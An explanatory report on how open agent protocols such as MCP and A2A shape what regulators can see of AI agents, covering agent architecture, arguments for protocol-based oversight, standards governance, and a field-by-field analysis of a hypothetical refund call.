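# Open protocols for AI agents and what they let regulators oversee

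## Agents, protocols and regulators: the background

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, whereas an agent can also look up the order and refund the customer. Since late 2024, agents have increasingly reached other systems through open protocols, which are published rules for messages that anyone may read and implement without permission. The models and most of the software behind the agents remain proprietary, and their owners keep the code, instructions and internal data from outsiders. The question for an authority that wants to supervise agents is therefore how much oversight the open protocols can support when the systems at either end are closed.

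There is no agreed point at which an AI system counts as an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guidance document from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set a working threshold for their catalogue of 30 widely used agents. Among other tests, a system had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own. A tool call is one structured request from an agent to an outside service, together with the reply.

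### The parts of an agent

An online shop might have a customer-service agent with two tools, one for looking up orders and one for paying refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Software around the model gathers the shop's instructions, the conversation so far, any stored notes about the customer and a description of the tools, and passes them to the model as text. The model asks to look up the order. The software does so and adds the delivery date and the price, £38, to the text for the model's next turn. The model then requests a £38 refund. The software checks the amount against the shop's limit, forwards the request to a payment company and passes the confirmation to the model, which writes the customer a short apology. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same loop in general terms. The agent plans,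 acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

At no point did the model itself touch the shop's money. It produced text, and the surrounding software turned some of that text into action. Engineers call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, maintains state and has effects outside itself. (Usage varies. Chan and colleagues say "scaffolding" for much the same thing, and Anthropic keeps "harness" for the instructions and guardrails.)

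Several parties control these parts. The developer makes the model or the agent software. The operator, here the shop, runs the agent for itself or for its users. The EU AI Act uses the term "deployer", which is close in meaning but not identical. A tool provider maintains a service that the agent calls. The user, here the customer, controls little beyond what they type.

| Part | In the refund agent | Who usually controls it | Open to outsiders? |
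|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that picks each next step | Developer | Usually not, though some developers publish their models |
| Instructions | The shop's refund policy, as text for the model | Operator, within limits that the developer sets | Rarely |
| Memory | Notes from the customer's earlier conversations | Operator or its platform supplier | No, and much of it is personal data |
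| Surrounding software | The loop, the refund limit, the log | Developer of the agent software; the operator chooses the settings | Some is open source, most commercial products are closed |
| Tools | The order database and the refund service | The shop for the database, the payment company for refunds | The description, to those who connect; seldom the code behind it |

Real arrangements are more complicated than the table. IMDA's diagram of the value chain has six roles because it separates the platform on which an agent runs from the company that assembles the agent. One organisation may fill several roles. The shop probably built very little of its own agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

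What each party can see depends on the part it controls. Chan and colleagues point out that the operator generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The payment company, for example, receives a request for £38 but never learns about the crack in the kettle. The shop could keep a record of the whole exchange but may choose not to for the sake of its customers' privacy. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers are difficult to observe and control, so even the operator may struggle to find out what information its agent draws on or how it stores data.

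### What a protocol standardises

When somebody opens the shop's website, the browser sends a short message to the shop's server, and the server replies. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) sets the form of both messages. The request contains a verb such as GET, the address of the page and a few lines about the browser. The reply contains a status number (404 if there is no such page) and the page itself. Because the rules are public, any browser can exchange messages with any server without a prior agreement between the companies involved. The rules cover only the messages, not how the shop's server works out its prices.

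Connecting AI applications to tools used to require custom work for each pair. Ten applications and twenty tools could need two hundred connectors, but if all thirty follow one protocol, each has to implement it only once. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open protocol for these connections. A tool provider sets up an MCP server, which on request returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, a study of nuclear licensing, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) emphasise that an agent discovers these tools while it is running, so programmers don't have to write connector code for that particular pairing.

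In the example, the payment company's server would list a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, and the shop's software would send a call with both filled in. Since the 28 July 2026 version of MCP, each call can carry everything the server needs to process it. Jones (2026) explains in *MCP Is Growing Up* that this makes running an MCP server much more like running any other web service.

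The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents. For example, if the kettle never arrives, the shop's agent may need to deal with the courier's claims agent. The courier publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. The shop's agent reads the card and opens a task, which Dave and colleagues describe as a unit of work whose status each side tracks as submitted, working, completed, or held up by a failure, a missing input or the need for a human's authorisation. The agents exchange messages within the task, which produces an artifact, in this case a decision on the claim.

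The refund tool did one specified thing, but the claims agent has its own model, instructions and tools, none of which the shop can access. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents this separation as a strength because agents on different platforms can share out complex work "without sharing internal memory". It probably is a strength for the two companies, but it may be a drawback for someone trying to reconstruct why the courier rejected the claim.

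### Origins, stewardship and adoption

Researchers tried to give software agents a common language long before today's language models. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two such efforts, KQML and FIPA-ACL, which labelled every message by its purpose, such as "request" or "inform". Neither provided internet-wide addressing, verifiable identity or governance, and both remained largely in research prototypes.

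MCP began at Anthropic. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the company released the protocol as open source on 25 November that year, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it on 23 June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, according to *A year of open collaboration* (Google Open Source Blog, 2026). IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A's first stable version followed in March 2026.

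The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts both protocols. The Linux Foundation launched it on 9 December 2025 with MCP as one of its founding projects, and A2A moved there in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) put the AAIF's membership at fewer than 40 organisations at launch and more than 250 by the time A2A moved. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that membership had reached 305 by 22 October, with new members including the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

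Anthropic says it made MCP open so that developers can design security into the shared infrastructure once, and so that companies will compete on the quality of their agents rather than on control of the connections. Whatever its motives, shared stewardship makes it harder for one vendor to rewrite the rules to suit itself. Jones also describes a policy that requires at least twelve months between deprecating an MCP feature and removing it, which matters to anyone who builds on the protocol, including regulators. But the stewards have commercial interests of their own. The top-tier members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed at its launch include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies whose closed models run nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index.

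MCP's use has grown steeply. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that monthly downloads of its software development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to add MCP to a product, rose from a little over 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the thirty days to 23 November 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million in July 2026. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are closer to actual use, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August those from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level. This ratio doesn't show the absolute number of calls, but growth on that scale is hard to attribute to repeated downloads.

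The evidence for A2A is mostly lists of adopters. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) repeated the figure in August. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps, so at least one deployment is on the scale of a mobile platform.

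None of these numbers measures the share of agents' actions that pass through either protocol. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which click and type in a browser as a person would. A refund agent of that kind could pay the customer through the payment company's website without making an MCP call.

### Who the regulators are

Most of the authorities with a stake in the refund agent are not dedicated AI regulators. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer and competition law, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority regulates financial services, and Ofcom supervises communications and online safety. The four work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published a joint paper on agents, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). A commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The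 DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), highlights one of the paper's examples, a retail assistant that could raise concerns for all four regulators at once. The refund agent comes close to that case because it makes statements about customers' rights, handles personal data and moves money, though Ofcom's online safety duties would probably matter only if it also dealt with what other users post.

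Other authorities deal specifically with AI. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. These institutes examine models and develop test methods. They cannot fine a shop over its refunds, but a regulator without its own engineers may well depend on their findings. "Regulator" is a convenient word for all these bodies, though they have different powers and want different information.

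### Five notions to keep apart

People who write about agents tend to use words like "transparent", "observable" and "auditable" loosely. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an exchange over A2A "structured, observable, and framework agnostic", and for the engineers at either end it may be all of these. A consumer authority does not sit at either end. The refund agent shows how a system can have one of the following properties and lack the next:

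- Transparency is information about a system in the hands of someone outside it: the shop may publish a page on how its agent handles refunds and still let nobody check the page against the agent.
- Inspectability is an outsider's ability to examine the system or its messages directly, without relying on the owner's description: a consumer authority might read this one shop's tool calls and have no idea how many other shops run the same agent.
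- Visibility, the term that Chan and colleagues chose, is knowledge of who uses agents, and where, why and how: an authority could hold a full register of shops with refund agents, and of what each shop uses its agent for, and be unable to establish why one customer got nothing on 3 March.
- Auditability means records good enough to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible: the shop's logs could prove in June that the agent had turned down hundreds of valid claims in March, when nobody was in a position to stop it.
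- Oversight is the ability to judge a system's conduct against a rule and to change or stop it, which here means that someone at the authority can recognise a wrongful refusal and make the shop correct the agent or switch it off.

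## The argument for regulating through protocols

The most developed case for supervising agents through their protocols comes from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. Tim O'Reilly, who founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and the economist Ilan Strauss started the project in early 2024. They first wanted to work out what AI companies should have to report to regulators, but now think regulators should focus on the points where AI systems exchange messages, because a working protocol already requires each side to disclose information to the other.

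### From company reports to protocols

O'Reilly took the original idea from the history of accounting. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how American companies misrepresented their finances to investors before the crash of 1929, and how an accountants' association responded by proposing "generally accepted accounting principles". The association mostly standardised methods that businesses had long used to understand their own affairs. Two laws, in 1933 and 1934, then required companies that sold shares to the public to register and publish truthful accounts in a standard format, but left the details of the format to the accountants. Auditors checked the accounts, and banks and investors read them before lending or investing. O'Reilly hoped for something similar in AI, and suspected that scrutiny by the market would provide far more oversight than a central AI auditing agency could.

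The project wanted these disclosures to cover AI in use. In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, published in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, O'Reilly compares a regulator who looks only at the safety of models to one who inspects cars at the factory and ignores the roads. But political support for new rules soon faded, the project struggled to find a standard vocabulary for such a young technology, and the plan stalled.

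Another idea was to use records that companies already keep. Software firms collect telemetry, a continuous stream of logs and measurements, to keep their services working. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, published in Asimov's Addendum in July 2025, argued that regulators should use it too, since it shows what a company thinks worth measuring and which of its promised safeguards actually run. A company might even meet its monitoring commitments under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by giving the authorities a secure, limited feed of this data.

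The same essay describes a small experiment in which its author asked ChatGPT for the telemetry it held on the author's own use. ChatGPT reported activity on 24 days of the past month, but the exported conversation logs showed 29. Most of the other figures also differed. The export contained only raw logs, and the processed telemetry stayed with OpenAI. The obvious weakness of telemetry as a basis for regulation is that it stays inside the company until the company chooses to hand it over or a law compels it to, whereas a protocol message has already been sent outside the company.

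The AI Disclosures Project (2025) published its main essay on protocols in March, four months before the one on telemetry, although the foreword to *One Year Later* lists telemetry first of the two ideas that the project came upon along the way. O'Reilly's account in Asimov's Addendum also goes straight from company disclosures to protocols. The project continued to support company reports. In October 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly called for AI companies to disclose important risks much as listed companies do, in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*.

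### Disclosures that the exchange depends on

A browser that requests a web page has to give an address for the reply and specify the page it wants. If either is wrong, the user doesn't get the page, so nobody needs to inspect the browser's maker to get this information. O'Reilly calls such disclosures functional. The AI Disclosures Project goes further and treats every networking protocol as a system of disclosures that work because the parties can't do business without them.

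O'Reilly's favourite example is the user-agent string, a line in a web request that names the program making it. A server may respond differently to Chrome than to curl, a command-line program. O'Reilly writes in Asimov's Addendum that the string is an operational signal within the protocol and "isn't a report filed with a regulator".

The example is slightly awkward, because anyone can set curl to identify itself as Chrome and the page will usually still arrive. A protocol enforces accuracy only in the details the exchange depends on. When the shop's agent asks the payment company for a £38 refund, the amount is accurate almost by definition, because that is what the customer will receive. If the request also had a field for the reason, the agent could enter anything there, and the customer would still get £38 unless somebody checked.

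A public protocol could also restrain the authorities, by letting companies that run agents know in advance what an authority will look at. Posted speed limits work in a similar way. They give the police a basis for stopping drivers who go too fast, but they also let drivers know how fast they may go. According to the AI Disclosures Project, American towns could use speed limits to extract fines from unsuspecting motorists until laws in the 1940s required them to put up a sign wherever the limit changed.

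O'Reilly then argues that outsiders can inspect protocols, and that governance depends on being able to observe what happens. Police watch for speeding cars, card processors watch payments for signs of fraud, and email providers filter out spam passing through their systems. O'Reilly wants regulators to look for similar places to observe AI, but concedes that these places are "still emerging".

The police are the only public authority in that list. Card processors and email providers see the traffic because they carry it, and they act on it because fraud and spam cost them money. This fits the accounting model, in which auditors and investors do most of the monitoring, but it works only as far as their interests match the public's. The payment company has good reason to look for fraudulent refunds, but little reason to care about refunds that the shop's agent wrongly refused.

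An open protocol also makes the exchanges between applications and tools easier for an authority to read, because it has only one format to learn and the documentation is public. If every pairing of application and tool still had its own custom connector, the authority would have to learn a new format for each.

### Code as a form of regulation

The idea that technical design can do some of what law does is older than AI agents. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that law, social norms, markets and architecture all regulate what people do, and that online the architecture is code. A website that requires a password keeps out people who don't have one, whether or not any law forbids them to enter. Programmers' choices therefore have effects like those of legislation, and a government can regulate people indirectly by regulating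 the code. A 1994 US law, for instance, required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could still tap them.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, call protocols "a deeper de facto law". The longer version, *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), links to Lessig's book and explains why this appeals to regulators: rules built into how a system operates can make compliance automatic and enforcement continuous, and can adapt to new circumstances much faster than legislation.

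But Lessig also argued in his book that governments find it harder to regulate through open code than through closed code, because users who dislike a feature can remove it. An authority can order a company to build a reporting function into its closed product, but if anyone may rewrite the software, somebody will probably offer a version without that function. O'Reilly's idea of functional disclosure partly answers this, because a developer who removes a field that the other side needs can no longer complete the exchange. It doesn't protect a field that serves only the regulator.

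### Open banking as a precedent

*Protocols and Power* is chiefly about competition. Moure and colleagues worry that big AI companies will lock in customers by hoarding context, meaning the conversations, files and preferences that make an assistant useful to a particular person. Open protocols would let people move this context between products. They want healthy markets that are "interoperable, decentralized, and transparent", but they say much less about transparency than about the other two.

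They recommend making the largest platforms open their interfaces to any developer whom the user authorises, and they cite banking as proof that this can work. The EU's PSD2 directive requires banks to give licensed financial companies free, real-time access to a customer's core account data and to let them initiate payments. The United States relied more on the market. American banks and financial technology firms set up a voluntary standard, FDX, which covers 660 kinds of data but gives nobody a right of access and leaves out payments. By August 2025, some 114 million customer connections used interfaces that followed it. Even so, Moure and colleagues thought American open banking might be going backwards, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had publicly complained that the intermediaries created security risks and strained the banks' systems.

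Open banking is good evidence that companies can share sensitive records through a standard interface on a large scale, and the European version shows that a law can make reluctant companies do it. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the companies that receive the data act for customers who have consented, and bank supervisors don't depend on these interfaces to examine banks. Bank records are also fairly uniform, while AI context, as Moure and colleagues accept, spans many more types of data and is changing quickly.

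The brief acknowledges two limits on what MCP can do, even for competitors. An AI application can reach only the data that a service such as GitHub or Slack chooses to expose, and the service may later restrict or close its interface, as Reddit, Twitter and Meta had all done. AI applications also withhold data of their own, such as conversation histories and stored memories. When the brief came out, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories even if the user agreed.

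A regulator would face both limits. The payment company decides what its refund tool reveals, the shop decides what its software passes on, and MCP gives an outsider no way to get the rest.

### The argument in six premises

Neither O'Reilly nor Strauss has set out a complete argument that protocols can give regulators oversight of agents. The six premises below are a reconstruction, based partly on what the project's members have written and partly on what that conclusion would need.

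1. Agents deal with other systems through protocols whose messages an outsider can read. The refund goes through as a structured call to the payment company, and not by some route that leaves nothing to read.
2. Someone can tie those dealings to a responsible party. An authority that finds a suspicious call can work out that this particular shop's agent made it, and on whose behalf.
3. Someone can keep a reliable record of the dealings. In June it is still possible to establish what the agent did in March, and nobody has altered the log in between.
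4. The record shows what the regulator has to judge. If the question is whether customers got the refunds they were entitled to, the record has to bear on entitlement as well as on payment.
5. The regulator can lawfully obtain the record, from whichever company holds it and in whichever country.
6. The regulator can act on it, which takes people who understand what they are reading and the power to make the shop correct the agent or switch it off.

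The argument works only if all six hold for the same event. For example, an authority needs both a log of the event and the right to see it.

The project's writings support some of the premises better than others. O'Reilly asserts the first directly. On the second, the AI Disclosures Project holds that agents will have to identify "those who set them in motion". It cites in support *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes shared technical systems outside the agents themselves. The first function that paper lists is attributing an agent's actions to a user or other legal entity. The telemetry essay bears on the third premise. O'Reilly and Strauss have doubts about the fourth themselves, because they believe that the operating metrics that guide a company's products stay hidden. They support the last two largely by analogy, comparing access to securities law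 and enforcement to the traffic police.

The argument can work even if its premises have exceptions. Traffic police see a tiny fraction of all speeding and presumably still slow people down. But each premise has to hold often enough, and it has to hold for the agents that do the most damage, which are not necessarily the easiest to trace.

### Who controls the standards

One objection to the whole approach is that AI companies write the protocols, so they would help decide what their own supervisor can see. Even if the rules stay neutral, a few popular services might handle most of the traffic.

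The best-known evidence of concentration comes from the project's own paper, *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025). It covers 2,874 MCP servers from a public directory and reports how many stars each had on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where stars are roughly equivalent to "likes" on social media. The top ten servers had 45.7% of all the stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Browser Use, which lets an agent operate a web browser, had the most, with 61,000.

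Stars are a rough proxy for use, as Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge. People star projects they never install, and the directory missed some servers that other directories listed. The data are also from September 2025, before most of the growth in MCP's use. But use of developer tools tends to be concentrated like this, so the pattern is probably real even if the exact percentages mean little.

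A regulator might welcome the concentration of use in a few servers, because ten busy servers are easier to watch than three thousand rarely used ones. Rosenblat and colleagues worry that the company behind a popular service can limit access or cut it off. They recommend that servers process data on the user's own computer where possible, beyond such a company's control. This is sensible advice about competition, but it could make oversight harder, because no outside company can record a call that never leaves the user's machine.

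They also propose that operators of widely used servers report their usage, the requests they refuse and the limits they set, so that regulators can spot bottlenecks early. This means relying on company reports again, because single exchanges over MCP don't reveal how a server treats its users as a whole.

Formally, individuals write the rules of the Model Context Protocol. No company has a reserved seat in the project, and maintainers keep their positions if they change employers. One reason for this, according to the project's governance proposal, is to prevent any single organisation from capturing it. Anyone can propose a change to the specification. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and the project's rules require maintainers to record their decisions and the supporting discussion where other maintainers can read them.

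Two lead maintainers have final authority. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only they can propose amendments to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation entity that houses the project must approve them. One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, first pitched MCP inside Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, was working at Anthropic when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the appointment in April. The same announcement added a core maintainer from Amazon Web Services, so the group extends beyond one company, but Anthropic's influence is clear.

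Open governance still lets a regulator's engineers read a proposal before it takes effect, object to it or submit one of their own, which a private system would not. The project expects lead maintainers to explain their reasoning in public, so a veto on, say, a mandatory field for the agent's operator would at least attract attention. A private company does not have to explain a decision to stop collecting some of its telemetry.

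Regulators can rely on privately written standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, accepts the accounting standards of a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, instead of writing its own. The comparison makes MCP look somewhat more independent than it is, because members of the accounting board have to cut ties with their previous employers when they join, whereas MCP's maintainers can keep working for the companies that a regulator would want to supervise.

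Extensions add to a protocol without changing its core. O'Reilly compares them to the early days of the web, when Microsoft and Netscape each built their own features on top of the basic web server, and the open-source server Apache stayed competitive by letting outside developers add theirs. The July 2026 version of MCP has a formal framework for extensions, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* ranks among the version's three most important changes. A financial regulator and a group of banks could in principle use the framework to define a standard way of naming the company behind each agent.

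At least one case is encouraging. OpenAI built a kit for putting other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, with poorly documented features that it didn't intend for other platforms. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and an open-source project later proposed a shared MCP extension for the same purpose. But that extension served all of their interests. An extension that mainly helped the authorities would attract few volunteers and would probably need legal backing, as accounting standards did.

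The harder problem is that a company can gain control without changing the standard. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, in Asimov's Addendum, compares this to Android, Google's mobile operating system. Android's core is open source, but phone makers that wanted Google's app store, maps or YouTube had to preinstall all of Google's apps. The EU ruled much of this arrangement illegal in 2018 and fined Google €4.34 billion.

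Something similar could happen around MCP. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a service that runs an agent's whole loop on OpenAI's computers, and Google later launched one of its own. OpenAI's built-in search and file tools sit close to the model, while a call to another company's MCP server has to travel out and back, so developers who care about speed have a reason to prefer the built-in tools. Each time they do, a step that might have crossed an open protocol happens inside one company's data centre.

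The software around the protocol is changing hands too. In May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, whose product many developers used to turn an ordinary business interface into an MCP server. *Open Source Ecosystems*, in Asimov's Addendum, describes this as capture of a complement, with MCP itself still open. (The newsletter had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, for the analysis, and reported that Claude's first attempt overstated the harm to competitors.)

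O'Reilly (2026), in *The Architecture of Participation*, accepts that successful open systems tend to produce dominant companies that later turn on their users, and expects capture to be hardest to undo in the physical infrastructure. Regulators could face a problem if MCP kept its public rules and open meetings while fewer of an agent's steps went through the protocol.

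## What an open protocol shows and what it leaves closed

The argument's first premise is that agents deal with other systems through protocols whose messages an outsider can read. MCP's rules are public, but very few people can read the messages sent under them. People easily confuse the two because they use "open" for a specification, the software that implements it, the traffic between two systems and the model at either end. Each of the four can be open while the others are closed.

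### Four kinds of openness

A specification is open if its rules are public, and software is open if outsiders may read its code. Traffic is open if a third party can read the messages. A model is open, in the usual loose sense, if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced.

The messaging app Signal has an open specification and open software but closed traffic. The nonprofit behind it publishes the encryption protocol and the app's source code. This makes the secrecy more credible, because experts who study them can confirm that only the people in a conversation can read it.

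In the 1990s, Microsoft kept the source code of its Windows file-sharing system private and did not publish the full rules of the protocol, but anyone on an office network could record the messages it sent. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows, worked out much of the format by watching this traffic.

A model can be open or closed regardless of whether the software and protocols around it are open. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, a coding agent for the command line, but the GPT models it normally uses are closed. A bank could do the reverse by downloading an open model, running it in its own data centre and connecting it to its tools in a format it has never disclosed.

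The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an open specification and open development kits, but almost no one can read its traffic. An agent's software usually reaches a remote MCP server over an encrypted connection (HTTPS), so the only parties who can read a refund call are the shop, the payment company and any intermediary that one of them allows to decrypt it. Some MCP traffic never reaches a network, because the agent's software and the MCP server can run on the same machine and pass text directly to each other. MCP also lets companies build their own channels for carrying messages.

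### The refund call, field by field

When the shop's agent decides to refund the £38, the software around the model sends the payment company a request in JSON-RPC, a simple public format for calling a function in another program. Part of the request is in the headers, the short labelled lines at the top of an HTTP message, and the rest is in the body. The fields below follow the current version of MCP, as set out in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) and *Streamable HTTP*, but the values are invented.

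| Field | Value in this call | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `Mcp-Method` (header) | `tools/call` | Required; must match the body |
| `Mcp-Name` (header) | `pay_refund` | Required for tool calls; must match the body |
| `id` | 7 | Required; the sender may use the number again once the reply arrives |
| `arguments` | Order 20417, amount 38.00 | The tool's own schema decides what goes here |
| `protocolVersion` | 2026-07-28 | Required |
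| `clientCapabilities` | The optional MCP features that the shop's software supports | Required |
| `clientInfo` | ShopAssistant 2.1 | Optional; nobody verifies it |
| `traceparent` | A long number for the whole chain of steps | Optional |

The request normally carries an access credential as well, which lets the payment company work out whose account is asking.

`clientInfo` looks like the most useful field for an authority, since it names the software behind the call. But the sender fills it in and the protocol doesn't check it. The specification describes it as meant for display, logging and debugging, and advises against using it for security decisions. It isn't compulsory either. The announcement of the release candidate, the near-final draft that Model Context Protocol (2026) put out for testing in May, gave the impression that every request would include it. The final text only recommends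 it, and lets companies configure their software to leave it out. (The sample request in the announcement shows `clientInfo` and omits the two metadata fields that really are compulsory.)

The specification reserves a few names for metadata like this, but none for the company operating the agent, the person the agent acts for, the model that chose the action or the reason for choosing it. Companies can add their own fields, but other companies can ignore them.

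The payment company's reply repeats the `id`, marks the result as complete and contains the confirmation. If the company first needs more input, such as a person's approval for a large refund, it says so in its reply, and the shop's software sends the call again with the answer attached. Anyone counting refund calls would then find two for a single refund.

Suppose instead that the agent decides the customer broke the kettle and refuses the refund. It sends no refund call, so the payment company never learns that the customer asked for one. The order look-up may leave a record, but the refusal appears only in the chat. A consumer authority looking for wrongful refusals would not find them in the MCP messages the payment company received, because those messages cover only refunds that were granted.

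### What the July 2026 revision changed

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 changed sessions, headers, trace identifiers and logging, all of which affect what an observer can learn. The release candidate and the final specification agree on the main points but differ in some details.

Until July, an agent's software opened a session with a server before it did anything else. The two sides exchanged protocol versions, capabilities and the software's name, and the server could issue a session number for the software to repeat in every later request. In its final changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026) removes the opening exchange and the session number, so the server must now be able to interpret each request without relying on earlier ones.

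An observer who obtains a single refund call can therefore interpret it without finding the exchange that came before. But nothing in the protocol automatically links one call to the next. If the shop's agent checks the original payment and then refunds it, the payment company receives two unconnected requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, the team at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, at first ran MCP servers without sessions, could no longer track which clients made which calls, and started using session numbers for its analytics.

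The loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because session numbers were never a good guide to which calls belonged together. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that abolished them, Alexander (2026) points out that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A session might cover part of one customer's conversation or several conversations at once. It also never linked calls to different servers, so it could not have connected the shop's order look-up to the payment company's refund.

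Alexander's replacement for the hidden session number is an explicit identifier, such as a shopping basket number, that a server issues and the model repeats in later calls. A refund case number could work the same way. It would be easier to follow than a hidden session number because it appears among the ordinary arguments, where anyone who can read the message can see it. However, the protocol doesn't mark it as special, so an observer has to guess from field names which numbers link calls together.

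Since July, two compulsory headers have carried the method and the tool name, so a relay between the shop and the payment company no longer has to read the whole body of a message to find out which tool the agent wants. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the headers, load balancers, the machines that spread traffic across servers, had to decrypt each message and then parse the body. The headers remove only the parsing. HTTPS encrypts headers along with everything else, so the shop's internet provider sees no more of the refund than before.

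The headers give no new information to a relay that can already decrypt the traffic, but they let it sort, count or block refund calls with much less processing. The payment company may also select certain arguments to be copied into headers. It could expose an amount in pence this way, since the rules allow whole numbers, text and yes-or-no values but not decimals. The proposal advises developers not to do this with personal data or passwords, because they would be visible to every relay and logging system along the way.

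A server has to reject a request whose headers and body disagree. This stops a client from labelling a refund as a harmless look-up to get it past a relay. The rule doesn't ensure that the contents are true, and *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) warns companies to treat the headers as hints from the client.

The revision standardized the names of three optional fields for traces. The important one is `traceparent`, a number that each system passes to the next. If the shop's software attaches one to the refund call, and the payment company records it and forwards it to its own banking service, engineers can later connect the records of all the steps. Model Context Protocol describes this as documenting what several development kits already did, so that no kit breaks the trace by using a different field name.

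A trace number passed from company to company makes more visible in principle, but only to someone who has the records from every company along the chain. The number itself reveals almost nothing. Nwodo and Garg don't regard traces as an audit trail, partly because companies typically keep them for only a sample of requests, and not for long.

The revision also deprecated logging, which let a server send messages about its own condition to the software that had called it. The messages were graded on eight levels, from debugging detail to emergency. The payment company's server might, for example, have reported that it couldn't reach a database. The deprecation matters little for oversight because the feature never kept a record of what agents did. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) also prohibits personal identifying information in these messages, so they would have been poor evidence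 about any one customer.

Model Context Protocol's maintainers proposed deprecating the logging feature because better logging tools already exist and the feature added work for every developer. They recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces, logs and measurements, or plain error output for programs on the same machine. *Deprecated features*, a Model Context Protocol page for Python programmers, says the protocol has no replacement for the feature. The first revision on or after 28 July 2027 is the earliest that could remove it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

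According to the release candidate announcement, all the deprecated methods would keep working for now. But the final changelog lists the removal of the command that set a logging level for a whole connection, and a server may now send log messages only for a request that specifically enables them. As a result, the shop will probably see less of the payment company's problems, since the company that produces OpenTelemetry records decides where they go. An outside authority loses no information, because it never received the log messages.

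### Who sees what

Each party to the refund sees a different part of it. The table assumes that the shop uses MCP over HTTPS and that the company that developed the model also hosts it. A gateway is a relay that a company puts between its agents and their tools to control the traffic.

| Vantage point | What is visible there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's device | The chat, including the complaint and the apology | Every tool call |
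| Operator (the shop) | The instructions, the chat, and both tool calls with their replies | The model's internal workings and the payment company's own processing |
| Model developer | All the text that the shop's software passes to the model | Checks in the shop's software, such as the refund limit |
| Gateway | The tool name in each call that passes through, and the amount if the gateway reads the body | The complaint, and any call that takes another route |
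| Tool provider (the payment company) | The refund call, the shop's account and the payment | The complaint, the order look-up and refunds that the agent refused |
| Network (an internet provider) | Which machines exchanged data, when, and roughly how much | The tool name, the amount and everything else inside the encryption |
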